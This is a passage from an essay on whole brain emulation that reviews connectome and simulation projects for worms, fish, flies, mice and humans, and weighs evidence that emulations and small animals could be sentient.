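Researchers mapped a fly's wiring before they could record most of its neurons, partly because the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen through its brain scatter light. Fish larvae are transparent, so researchers could film nearly the whole brain long before they could map its wiring. In 2013, Ahrens and colleagues recorded about 80,000 neurons in a larva once a second. The 2025 dataset ZAPBench contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one larva as it responded to moving patterns, flashes of light and other visual scenes.

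In 2022, Svara and colleagues published images of the whole brain of a zebrafish larva, taken five days after fertilization and detailed enough to show synapses. Software has traced the neurons, but people are still correcting the result. Another team is mapping the brain of the larva whose neural activity was recorded for ZAPBench, which would give modellers the wiring and activity of one individual. This kind of work was still under way in autumn 2026, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language news article that names fish as the next step after the fly.

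Without a finished map, modellers have simulated parts of the fish or ignored its wiring. A 2024 model by Vishwanathan and colleagues covers about 3,000 brainstem neurons and correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. That year, Liu and colleagues simulated a larva with a body and two virtual eyes, then built a robot version. Both could hold their place in moving water using vision alone, but each unit in their model brains represented a population of neurons. A third group trained a network on the ZAPBench film to predict the next frames of brain activity. The network has no body and receives no information about what the fish saw.

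The fish larva has slightly fewer neurons than the fly, so a strict ascending order would put the fish first. The fly came first because its map was finished sooner.

### The mouse

The largest piece of mouse brain with both its wiring and its activity recorded is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, set up the project, MICrONS, in 2016. Scientists recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse for almost 20 hours in total over six days. They then sliced and photographed the same tissue, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The main results appeared in 2025. The volume has nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain but about ten times as many synapses as FlyWire counted. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry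 a neuron's output.

Simulations of the mouse brain have grown much faster than maps of it. In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute published a model of a column of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. In 2025, the institute and several Japanese partners used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that the researchers want to use the simulation to study how Alzheimer's disease damages neural networks and how seizures spread through the brain, and to test treatments.

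The Fugaku model's structure comes from databases of cell types and of connections between regions. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex, so the model's individual connections cannot copy those of any particular mouse. The model also covers only the cortex, which has about 9 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons. It is therefore not a whole brain emulation, even though it has about 70 times as many neurons as the fly model. Its builders nonetheless intend to give it diseases, which could cause suffering if the model were sentient.

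### What a whole mouse map would cost

Published estimates for a complete mouse connectome differ by a factor of at least 70. The 2023 Wellcome report estimated that proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion, and that the project would take up to 17 years and produce about 500 petabytes of images. Recent fish projects have cost $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, which matches the low end of the Wellcome range.

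According to the Asimov Press essay, $100 million and about five years could now be enough, or roughly $1.40 per neuron. This estimate relies on three inventions. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to about twenty times its original size, so that ordinary light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. The non-profit E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes" that make each neuron glow in its own colour, so it is easier to follow. Google's PATHFINDER software checks about 67,200 cubic micrometres of traced tissue an hour.

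All three exist, but nobody has combined them at anything like this scale. At PATHFINDER's stated rate, a single process would need more than 700 years to get through a mouse brain, so the plan would require either very many processes running in parallel or barcodes that remove most of the checking. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the barcode method unproven at scale, so the $100 million figure is best read as a target.

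Current projects are much smaller. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme of 11 projects to develop methods for mapping whole brains. One of them, a $33 million collaboration between Harvard, Google and others, aims to map 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The collaboration appears to have continued without the agency's support after funding priorities changed in early 2025. An Allen Institute project is imaging up to 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3 per cent of a mouse brain, with two electron microscopes that each use 91 beams. Imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes.

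### Humans and other primates

Researchers have mapped only tiny pieces of primate brain at the level of synapses. Two studies, published in 2020 and 2022, examined small samples of macaque cortex. The first found that macaque neurons receive between a fifth and a half as many synapses as mouse neurons. In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The map's data took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had fully corrected 104 of its neurons by the time it was published.

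At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a marmoset's brain would need about 12 times as much storage as images of a mouse's, a macaque's about 200 times and a human's at least 2,000 times. The largest plan to image a whole human brain avoids this problem by using a lower resolution. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten X-ray facilities in Asia and the Pacific, aims to image one at 300 nanometres, which will show cells and long-distance fibres but not individual synapses.

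Others plan to model human brains without a complete map. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and her co-authors use "digital twin" more strictly, to mean a model of one living person that is updated with new measurements of that person. In a review summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, they argue that measurement limits such models more than computing power does. They expect builders to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistics about larger ones and brain scans of the individual. If they are right, human models will not have to wait for a complete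 human or mouse connectome.

### Large simulations came before small ones

Simulating a large brain is easy if the wiring doesn't have to be correct. In 2009, researchers at IBM ran a model of cortex with about 1.6 billion simplified neurons, more than 20 times as many as a mouse has. In 2015, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published a much more detailed model of a tiny piece of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons, including their branches and ion channels. A later version has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The table compares these with the models described above and with a 2021 simulation of the human cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons.

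| Year | Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Cortex (IBM) | 1.6 billion | Statistical rules |
| 2015 | Piece of rat cortex (Blue Brain) | 31,000 | Inferred from the shapes of neurons |
| 2021 | Human cerebellum | 68 billion | Statistical rules |
| 2024 | Whole fly brain (Shiu) | 127,400 | Connectome |
| 2024 | Worm with a body (BAAIWorm) | 136 | Connectome, with fitted strengths |
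| 2024 | Larger piece of rat cortex (Blue Brain) | 4.2 million | Inferred from the shapes of neurons |
| 2025 | Whole mouse cortex (Fugaku) | Nearly 10 million | Databases of cells and regional connections |

Most of the largest models test what a supercomputer can do. In the cerebellum simulation, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues connected neurons at random, with probabilities that depended on the distance between them. The model took almost ten minutes to simulate each second of brain activity. It reproduced some of the firing behind a reflex that steadies the eyes, at rates similar to those in animals. The Fudan University model of 86 billion neurons was also mainly a test of feasibility.

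Blue Brain's researchers placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of cortex, assumed that synapses could form wherever the branches came close enough, and then removed connections until their density matched that of real tissue. They later simulated the movement of a whisker by injecting current into the neurons that would carry the signal, and the response resembled recordings from living animals. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result was realistic only in a statistical sense. Different combinations of settings can produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't show that the model produces it the way the brain does.

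Under the table's definition of wiring, these models are simulations rather than emulations, so they don't break the rule of ascending order. But that doesn't settle the welfare question. The requirement for an accurate connectome separates models that copy a particular brain from models that don't, and is not a test for sentience. A detailed model of rat cortex with invented but plausible connections might be more or less likely to feel something than a crude model of a fly with the correct ones, and anyone who gives the rat model even a small chance of sentience has to take its welfare into account.

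Even among models based on connectomes, researchers have started on more complex species before finishing simpler ones. Shiu's whole-brain fly model appeared in the same year as a worm model with fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and mapping of the mouse brain began years before either. This is a second difficulty for the argument for ascending order, which assumes that researchers learn from each species before they begin the next. The people now building mouse models are working without what they might have learned from a completed worm or fly emulation.

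### The reasons researchers give

Researchers mostly choose a species for what they can measure in it. Zanichelli and colleagues say the worm is cheap to keep, varies little and can be simulated on an ordinary computer. It is probably also the only common laboratory animal that researchers could model in extreme detail. But many of its neurons don't spike, so lessons from it may not apply to other animals. Fish larvae are transparent and have a brain organised like that of other vertebrates, but they change from day to day as they grow. Adult flies are stable, behave in more complex ways and come with excellent genetic tools. Wei-Chung Allen Lee, one of the leaders of the brain-and-nerve-cord map, also cites these tools, which let researchers control and record single neurons.

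The case for emulating a mouse is largely medical. Mice are already the standard animal for studying human disease, and a simulated mouse might replace some experiments on live ones. Zanichelli and colleagues also predict that a successful mouse emulation would "trigger massive investments" in human emulation. This prediction supports the earlier concern that success with one species may lead people to build emulations they otherwise wouldn't have, and suggests that the effect could be largest at the step from mouse to human.

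Their strategy is to emulate worms, flies and fish in detail while developing better technology for mapping mammal brains and computers that can emulate them. They hope to learn from small brains how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, then apply this to mammals, whose brains are too large for anyone to record every cell. Working in parallel saves time, but a mouse connectome could be ready before the small-animal emulations that were supposed to show how to use it.

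The reasons in all these accounts are scientific, medical or financial. Zanichelli and colleagues say in their preface that they left ethics out because theirs is a technical document, and Eon's list of limits is also technical. Ethics does influence one choice of species in the field report, but the aim is to protect living subjects. It is not acceptable to genetically alter a person's neurons so that researchers can watch or control them with light, which is partly why recordings of single human neurons come from patients who need surgery or have agreed to brain implants. The report describes no comparable limit on what researchers may do to a simulated brain.

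## Whether an emulation can feel what the animal feels

An animal could be sentient without its emulation being sentient. The formula for expected suffering accounts for this with *q*, the probability that an emulation is sentient if the animal it copies is. Serious positions on *q* range from zero to nearly one. Most of that disagreement applies equally to all software, so it has little effect on whether to start with flies or mice. A difference in *q* between fly and mouse emulations would affect that choice.

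### Sandberg's principle

Sandberg advises researchers to assume by default that an emulation could have the original's mental properties. In the wording that Ars Technica quotes, they should treat an emulation as they would the animal "absent countervailing evidence".

In a fuller version of Sandberg's tail-pinching example, a researcher pinches a laboratory rat's tail, and the rat squeals and runs away. Under animal research rules, this is a serious matter. The researcher then puts on virtual reality gloves and pinches the tail of a simulated rat. Sandberg asks whether this is as bad. Under his rule, the researcher should act as though it is until someone finds a relevant difference, such as electrical activity unlike a real rat's. He adds that nobody has experienced suffering as software, but that this is weak evidence that it can't happen, because people have only ever been flesh and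 blood.

The rule covers how researchers should behave and does not give a value for *q*. An emulation that "could" have a rat's feelings may still be unlikely to have them. Setting *q* to 1 would be cautious for someone deciding whether to give a virtual rat virtual painkillers, but not for someone comparing two research plans, because overestimating the suffering of emulated flies could lead researchers to start with mice.

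The rule is most plausible if functionalism is true, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes an animal withdraw, guard the wound and avoid the same danger later. An emulation reproduces the causal relations in the original brain, so if functionalism is true, a faithful enough emulation would feel pain.

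Chomanski reports an argument by Tyler Bancroft (2013). Bancroft argues that consciousness is a product of the brain and that brain cells obey physical laws, so mathematicians can describe the cells as precisely as they like and computers can solve the equations. He concludes that people must consider the possibility that such a computation is conscious. Even this modest conclusion assumes that solving the equations for a process can be enough to produce what the process produces. The philosopher John Searle gave the standard reply in 1980, when he pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

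The philosopher Jonathan Birch, author of *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), wants decisions that don't depend on settling this dispute. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes asking whether a system is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither. A sentience candidate is a system with a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. In an interview with Strickland, in *Worry About Sentient AI*, he suggested that if OpenWorm succeeded, its developers might move on to an "OpenFly" and an "OpenMouse". OpenMouse would emulate a brain that is sentient in its biological form, and it might be sentient too because it would re-create the same computations. Birch told 80,000 Hours that he gives no current theory of consciousness more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. Anyone who shares that uncertainty will find it hard to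 justify a *q* very close to zero or one.

### Biological objections

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that prospects for emulating a mind depend on which theory of consciousness is true. He considers three:

- On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain has a further thought about it.
- On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes at once, such as reasoning, speech and movement.
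- On the biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, consciousness depends on the particular machinery of neurons, including the way they convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

The first two are functional theories, so they allow a computer to be conscious. On the biological theory, a conventional computer could not be conscious, even if its program copied a brain exactly.

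Block's best-known evidence comes from experiments in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then directs them to one row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that people consciously see all the letters but can report only a few, so being conscious of something can't be the same as having it available for report. Other philosophers dispute this inference. Even if Block is right, the result counts against some functional theories but doesn't show that consciousness needs living cells.

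Mandelbaum bases his own case on neuromodulators, which a connectome leaves out, and doesn't claim that the biological theory is true. In *C. elegans* neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse, and they can silence a whole circuit or switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts. He thinks a functionalist who accepts this evidence may have to look below the level of neurons for the processes that matter for consciousness, perhaps as far as biochemistry. An emulation could then be conscious in principle but would need far more detail than supporters of emulation expect. He was writing about uploading human minds, but the argument applies just as well to flies.

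Other writers connect sentience more closely with life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that consciousness may depend on the processes by which a living body regulates and maintains itself. He thinks brains don't divide cleanly into software and hardware, so there may be no program to copy. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path of development, but more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Metazoa* (2020), emphasises large-scale electrical patterns in nervous systems, such as rhythms that spread across many cells. A computer can represent these patterns without producing them in its own circuits.

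In *Self-maintenance and the evidence for artificial sentience*, Hansen and Olesen make a more limited point in reply to Birch, who tries to stay neutral about whether sentience requires life. Some markers of sentience in animals help keep the animal alive, and these markers may be less reliable in an artificial system that doesn't maintain itself. For example, a fly protects organs it needs by cleaning its antennae, but a virtual fly would run just as well with dirty ones.

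Integrated information theory leads to a different objection, based on the computer's physical structure rather than the absence of life. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in ways that can't be captured by treating it as separate pieces. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, two of its leading proponents, argued in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015) that a conventional computer would experience next to nothing even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain. Its circuits divide into small modules that have little effect on one another, whatever program they run. Under the same theory, a machine whose physical circuits are connected like a brain's could be conscious. Many researchers reject the theory, partly because it implies that very simple systems have some consciousness.

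According to Chomanski, Sandberg describes emulation partly as a way to test the philosophical assumptions behind it. A working emulation could show that copying a brain's structure is enough to reproduce behaviour, but not whether the emulation feels anything, because a functionalist and a biological theorist could predict the same behaviour.

### Why a doubt about all software cancels

The probability that software can feel at all, *c*, is the same for both species, so it cancels out of the break-even condition, as any shared factor does. The table gives a hypothetical example in which, if software can feel, the fly stage adds 40 units of suffering and prevents 100.

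| Probability that software can feel | Added by fly runs | Prevented in mouse runs | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 50% | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Starting with flies is better by the same ratio in every row, but the absolute difference between the two plans is much smaller in the last row. If the probability is exactly zero, the plans are equal.

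The cancellation applies only to suffering in software. Suppose the fly stage also requires experiments on living animals that add one unit of suffering. That unit doesn't shrink with *c*, so it outweighs the benefit once the probability that software can feel falls below about 1.7 per cent. If the fly stage instead reduced the suffering of living animals, people who doubt that software can feel would have a stronger reason to start with flies than the table suggests. For those who think emulations almost certainly feel nothing, the effect on living animals may be all that matters.

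Hardware could also make *q* differ between fly and mouse models. If integrated information theory is true, fly models on ordinary computers would have almost no chance of feeling anything. If researchers later built mouse models on chips whose physical connections resembled a brain's, those models could have a much higher *q*.

A less obvious exception arises because people's views about software sentience are often correlated with their views about animal sentience. Suppose someone gives equal probability to two theories. On the first, flies and mice are both sentient because they are living animals with brains, but no software is sentient. On the second, sentience requires higher-order thoughts, and a faithful emulation feels whatever the animal feels. Mice have these thoughts, and flies have a 10 per cent chance of having them.

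This person is certain that mice are sentient and gives a mouse emulation a 50 per cent chance of being sentient, so *q* for mice is 50 per cent. They give flies a 55 per cent chance but a fly emulation only 5 per cent, because it can be sentient only if the second theory is true and flies meet its standard. So *q* for flies is 5/55, or about 9 per cent. Using the mouse's 50 per cent for flies as well would make a sentient fly emulation seem more than five times as likely as it is.

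The pairing in this example is realistic. Godfrey-Smith takes insect sentience seriously but doubts that programs can be sentient, while the higher-order theory allows that emulations could be sentient but sets requirements that a small brain may not meet. People who combine their views in this way have a further reason to favour emulating simple animals first, even if every emulation is equally faithful. This reason doesn't apply to someone who thinks fairly simple information processing is enough for sentience, because on that view a fly and its emulation would probably both be sentient.

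### How fidelity changes the probability

Early models have simplified neurons, no learning and often no body. Their lack of neuromodulators may matter most for suffering. Mandelbaum points out that mood drugs, such as those that act on serotonin, change the brain's chemistry rather than its wiring. Shiu's fly model has almost no neuromodulation. If an animal's good and bad states depend on neuromodulators, the model lacks much of what would make an experience unpleasant, even if it could taste or see.

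A missing body is easier to fix. Some philosophers hold that the body is part of the mind, so a brain model without one would lack the complete mind needed to feel. Mandelbaum replies that this only means an emulation needs suitable surroundings, and that supplying inputs, outputs and objects is far easier than copying a brain. It is less clear what a lack of learning implies. A person who can't form new memories can still be in pain, so a model that never learns might also suffer. But it couldn't learn to avoid what hurt it, so researchers would lose one of the signs of pain they look for in animals.

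Whether an emulation can feel may depend more on which parts of the brain it includes than on how many neurons it has. Birch told 80,000 Hours that some theories place simple conscious experience in the midbrain, a region below the cortex, while others require the cortex. Supporters of midbrain theories tend to be more open to sentience in insects, because a structure in the bee's brain called the central complex seems to do a similar job. If a midbrain theory is right, a model of a whole fly brain is a stronger candidate for conscious experience than the Fugaku simulation of a mouse, because the fly model includes the counterpart to the midbrain and the mouse simulation includes only the cortex. A cortical theory would favor the mouse simulation.

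Experience with two or three species should raise *q* for later emulations, such as those of mice, because researchers will have better tools and a better idea of which details to include. But modellers can simulate small brains in more detail than large ones. BAAIWorm's neurons, for example, are far more detailed than those in Shiu's fly model. If sentience depends on processes below the level of whole neurons, the most detailed worm model could have a higher *q* than the first mouse emulation.

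If fidelity does improve, an early mouse run and a late one no longer involve the same expected suffering. The condition for starting with flies becomes

*N* × *s*(fly) < *M* × *s*(mouse, without fly work) − *M′* × *s*(mouse, after fly work)

where each *s* is an average over the runs in that plan. As in the earlier example of better mouse models, a higher *q* after the fly work makes the condition harder to meet.

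### Whether there is a threshold

Sentience might begin suddenly. Birch explains that, on the global workspace theory, information from different parts of the brain competes for access to a workspace, which broadcasts it back to the senses and onwards to planning and movement. A model without the connections for broadcasting would have no workspace, and adding them might make it sentient all at once. The theory doesn't link that point to the 90 or 95 per cent of neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model.

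Even if sentience has a sharp threshold, *q* would rise gradually with fidelity, because nobody knows where the threshold lies. Suppose fidelity runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. A model at 30 then has a 30 per cent chance of being past it, and a model at 60 has a 60 per cent chance. Researchers therefore can't keep fidelity just below the threshold and run as many models as they like without adding to expected suffering.

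Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, give a thought experiment with a gradual increase of this kind. A company that has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys makes its first emulation of a human brain, Emma, by averaging the scans of thousands of people. At first, her processing is so incoherent that it's unclear whether she can be conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she resembles someone dreaming or in psychosis, and plausibly has emotions and conscious thoughts. She needs about another million years of trial and error to think coherently. Bradley and Saad don't present Emma as a typical case, but her story shows that a company could emulate simpler animals first and still put its human emulation through a long period of dysfunction.

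Emma's middle period is worrying because she is similar enough to a working brain that she is probably conscious, but different enough that much could go wrong. The same could be true of emulated mice. In the hypothetical figures below, mice are sentient, every run lasts an hour, and all suffering is equally intense.

| Mouse model | Runs | Chance of sentience | Share of time suffering | Expected hours of suffering |
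|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 400 | 1% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Intermediate | 400 | 30% | 50% | 60 |
| Faithful | 200 | 60% | 5% | 6 |

The total is 69.6 hours. If work on flies made all the crude runs unnecessary, it would save only 3.6 hours, or about 5 per cent. If it made half of the intermediate runs unnecessary, it would save 30 hours, or 43 per cent. The number of failed mouse runs that fly work prevents is therefore a poor measure of its benefit. Fly work may prevent very little suffering if its lessons only stop a mouse model from falling silent, but it could prevent a lot if they correct a nearly normal model.

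### Why lifelike behaviour is weak evidence

Behaviour is evidence of sentience only if it would be less likely without sentience. Birch says that when a mouse behaves as though it were in pain, the best explanation is that it feels something. Language models are different because their training data contain whatever a system would need to seem sentient. He calls this the gaming problem and recommends looking for deeper computational features instead.

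A virtual animal can have a similar problem without any language. Eon's virtual fly does, because a trained controller moves its legs. Suppose someone gives a model of this kind a 5 per cent chance of being sentient, and its controller is equally likely to produce lifelike walking whether or not the model is sentient. Seeing it walk should leave the estimate at 5 per cent. Now suppose the model starts to guard an injured leg, which nobody trained or programmed it to do. If this would happen in 60 per cent of sentient models and 6 per cent of the others, the estimate should rise to about 34 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the origin of a behaviour matters more than how convincing it looks.

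Researchers can test where a behaviour comes from by altering the brain model, as the BAAIWorm team did by removing synapses. Because of that test, the virtual worm's movement is better evidence about its brain model than Eon's video is about Eon's. But crawling towards food is by itself only weak evidence of feeling.

A lack of behaviour can mislead too. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors believed she was in a vegetative state and treated her as though she needed no pain relief. She later recovered and wrote about what she had experienced. Specialists who reviewed diagnoses of patients with disorders of consciousness estimated that about 40 per cent were wrong. Adrian Owen's group found signs of awareness in some apparently vegetative patients by asking them to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and finding their way around their house for "no", then looking for the matching patterns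 in brain scans. A brain model without a body also can't squirm or cry out, so its lack of movement isn't evidence that it is comfortable.

Modellers can read the activity of every neuron in an emulation, so comparing that activity with the real animal's, as Sandberg suggests, is a better test than watching a virtual body. But developers can fit a model to neural recordings, just as they can fit a controller to films of walking flies. A match is therefore better evidence when it appears under conditions the developers did not use in training, such as a new smell, a damaged nerve or a dose of anaesthetic.

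## Whether worms and flies can suffer

The argument for emulating simple animals first is strongest if *p*, the probability that a species is sentient, is close to zero for *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. It weakens as their probabilities approach the mouse's. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, Brown and Birch write that most people now accept that other mammals are sentient, but that nobody has a conclusive test for animals as distant from humans as insects.

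### The eight criteria

Because animals cannot report pain, researchers look for features of the brain and behaviour that tend to accompany it. In 2021, Birch and colleagues set out eight criteria in a review for the UK government, which then extended its animal welfare law to crabs, lobsters, octopuses and their relatives. The criteria are:

1. **Nociceptors:** the animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
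2. **Integrative brain regions:** parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. **Integrated nociception:** nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. **Analgesia:** painkillers, or similar chemicals made by the body, change how it responds to harm.
5. **Motivational trade-offs:** it weighs avoiding harm against getting something it wants, such as food.
6. **Flexible self-protection:** it tends or guards an injury in ways that suit the injury.
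7. **Associative learning:** it learns to connect harm with a new cue.
8. **Analgesia preference:** it seeks out painkillers when injured.

Reviewers rate how confident they are that a group of animals meets or fails each criterion. Under the framework, the evidence for sentience counts as substantial if they are highly confident that the group meets at least three criteria, and as strong if they are highly confident that it meets at least five. These labels are not probabilities. In a discussion of Barrett, Chittka and colleagues' *Short research summary*, which describes a review of pain in insects, the entomologist Meghan Barrett says the criteria help people decide whether to take the idea of pain in an animal seriously, but don't yield any particular level of belief.

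A score is hard to turn into a probability, partly because the criteria overlap. An animal can't meet the third without meeting the first two. Suppose the initial estimate that an animal is sentient is 5 per cent, and the animal then meets six criteria, each twice as likely to appear in a sentient animal as in a non-sentient one. The estimate would rise to 77 per cent if the six were independent, but only to 17 per cent if they overlapped so much that they carried as much information as two independent criteria. Nobody knows how much they overlap, or whether "twice as likely" is roughly right.

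Several of the criteria are meant to separate reflexes from responses that the brain controls. The Chittka Lab, which studies insect minds, describes an experiment in which hungry flies were less likely than well-fed flies to jump away from extreme heat. Decapitated flies can still jump, but hunger no longer affects whether they do, so a fly needs its brain only to take hunger into account. The effect of hunger is better evidence of pain than the jump alone, but it isn't proof, because the human brain also adjusts breathing and heart rate without the person feeling anything.

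### Evidence from the worm

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has nociceptors and moves away from harmful stimuli. Elwood (2016), who studies pain in crabs and their relatives, uses nematodes to illustrate that an animal can do this without feeling pain.

But worms do more than withdraw. *The conscious nematode*, a forum post about the evidence for consciousness in *C. elegans*, quotes the philosopher Kristin Andrews at length on what researchers have found. Worms have short-term and long-term memory and can learn associations involving taste, smell, temperature and oxygen. Morphine changes how quickly they react to heat, and the effect depends on the dose. When hungry enough, they will cross a noxious barrier to reach food.

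Birch and colleagues do not count this last behaviour as a true trade-off, because one reflex may simply be suppressing another. A similar case supports their caution. Hungry worms tolerate an unpleasant smell for longer than fed ones, and a circuit of two sensory neurons and three interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons) can account for this. The human spinal cord and retina contain circuits with a similar layout, and neither is thought to produce experience by itself. But the same objection could eventually apply to larger animals, because once researchers know every neuron involved in a behaviour, they can describe it without mentioning feelings, even if the animal has them.

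Andrews concludes that the worm clearly meets the first, second, fourth and seventh criteria. Barrett disagrees about the second. She cites the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine's view that the worm has no integrative brain regions, and adds that because the connectome is complete, this is evidence that the regions don't exist rather than a gap in the research. Andrews relies on a newer map of the nerve ring, the cluster of neurons around the worm's throat, which shows separate circuits carrying sensory information to a place where it is combined. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a brain region in an animal with 300 neurons. It also makes little difference to the score, because under the framework, meeting only the other three criteria still counts as "substantial" evidence of sentience.

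Recent evidence comes from *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode* (2023), in which Tee, Young and colleagues placed worms on a small patch of the bacteria they eat and passed an alternating current through the plate. At 30 volts, the worms sped up from about 0.1 millimetres a second to between 0.2 and 0.3, and many left the food. A five-second shock kept them moving fast for about a minute and a half. At 75 volts, most worms slowed down during the shock and sped up once it stopped.

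Tee and colleagues compare this with four features that the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs consider typical of emotional states in any animal:

- **Persistence:** the state outlasts its cause. The worms' response clearly did.
- **Scalability:** a stronger stimulus has a stronger effect. The higher voltage produced a longer response after the shock, although a full minute at 75 volts produced none.
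- **Valence:** the state is good or bad for the animal. The worms ignored food, which normally has a powerful influence on them.
- **Generalisation:** the state affects how the animal responds to other things. The evidence is again that the worms ignored food.

Shock experiments suggest that worms may have something akin to fear. The persistence of their fast movement is convincing evidence. Worms given five separate shocks stayed fast for longer than worms shocked continuously, so tiredness doesn't explain why the response fades. Mutant worms that could not process certain neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons use as signals) stayed fast for much longer, which suggests that these chemicals normally help end the state.

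The case for valence is much weaker, because a worm might ignore food for reasons unrelated to feeling bad. The worms also showed no preferred direction as they fled. A better test would be whether they learn to avoid a smell paired with the shock, or give up food to prevent another shock.

Other researchers interpret the effects of shocks differently. In *Modulating Behavior in C. elegans Using Electroshock and Antiepileptic Drugs*, Risley, Kelly and colleagues (2016) found that shocks paralysed worms and made their muscles twitch, after which the worms recovered and moved normally. They use the effect as a model of seizures. A seizure might help to explain why worms slowed down at 75 volts, but not why they sped up at 30. The laboratory behind the 2023 experiment has since published its method for others to use. In that protocol, *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion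 Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues (2026) describe the response as reliable. If it is, the dispute is only about what the behaviour means.

### A line between worms and insects, or no line at all

*Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (Klein and Barron, 2016) argues that insects have experiences and nematodes don't. The argument starts with evidence from the human brain. Damage to the cortex can change what a person experiences, but no single part of the cortex seems necessary for having experiences at all, whereas damage to the midbrain can remove consciousness altogether. To explain this, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker proposed that the midbrain combines information about an animal's surroundings, body position and needs into a single model, which the animal uses to decide what to do next. On his account, this unified point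 of view makes experience possible.

Klein and Barron then look for the same functions in insects. The central complex tracks the animal's position and movement. The mushroom bodies store what it has learned. Other circuits adjust its responses to hunger, sleep and arousal, and possible actions compete until one is selected. The anatomy is quite different from a vertebrate's, but Klein and Barron think the organisation is similar enough to support experience. They reject the objection that insect brains have too few neurons, because they think the number matters only if it changes how the brain is organised.

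The worm's nervous system is also centralised and combines several senses, but Klein and Barron say it has no way of locating the worm or the objects around it in space. Hungry worms move more and spread out at random, whereas hungry ants, bees and rodents return to places where they found food before, even if none is there now. Klein and Barron conclude that a worm only responds to its present surroundings.

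Later evidence has weakened this contrast. In 2021, Gourgou and colleagues showed that worms can learn which arm of a T-shaped maze contains food and still choose it after the food cues are gone. This seems to contradict the claim that worms respond only to what is around them. But turning the right way at one junction requires much less than a map of the surroundings, so worms probably still don't meet Klein and Barron's criterion.

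Even if Klein and Barron are right that insects have experiences, it doesn't follow that insects can suffer. Lamey (2016) points out in *Subjective experience and moral standing* that they do not try to show that insects feel pleasure or pain. An animal that saw the world but never minded anything in it would be conscious without being sentient in the sense used here. Klein and Barron's model includes the animal's needs, which makes such a creature somewhat less likely, but *p* should still be lower than the probability that flies have experiences.

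In the abstract reproduced in *New paper in Mind & Language*, Andrews describes three ways to respond to the evidence from *C. elegans*. Scientists can accept that the worms are conscious, reject the particular markers that worms satisfy, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. Irvine takes the second option, assuming that worms are not conscious and concluding that nociceptors, trade-offs and associative learning are poor evidence of consciousness. Andrews takes the third, arguing that only a secure theory of consciousness could settle which animals are conscious. She thinks scientists are more likely to develop such a theory if they start from the hypothesis that all animals are conscious and ask how their experiences differ.

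Andrews's proposal reverses a long-standing habit of leaving animals like worms out of consciousness research. Aeon's *Are we ready to study consciousness in crabs and the like?* quotes an influential paper by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who assumed that some higher mammals were conscious and thought it was not worth arguing about octopuses, flies or nematodes. Andrews makes a good case that this approach isn't neutral, because excluding worms from the research ensures that they contribute no evidence.

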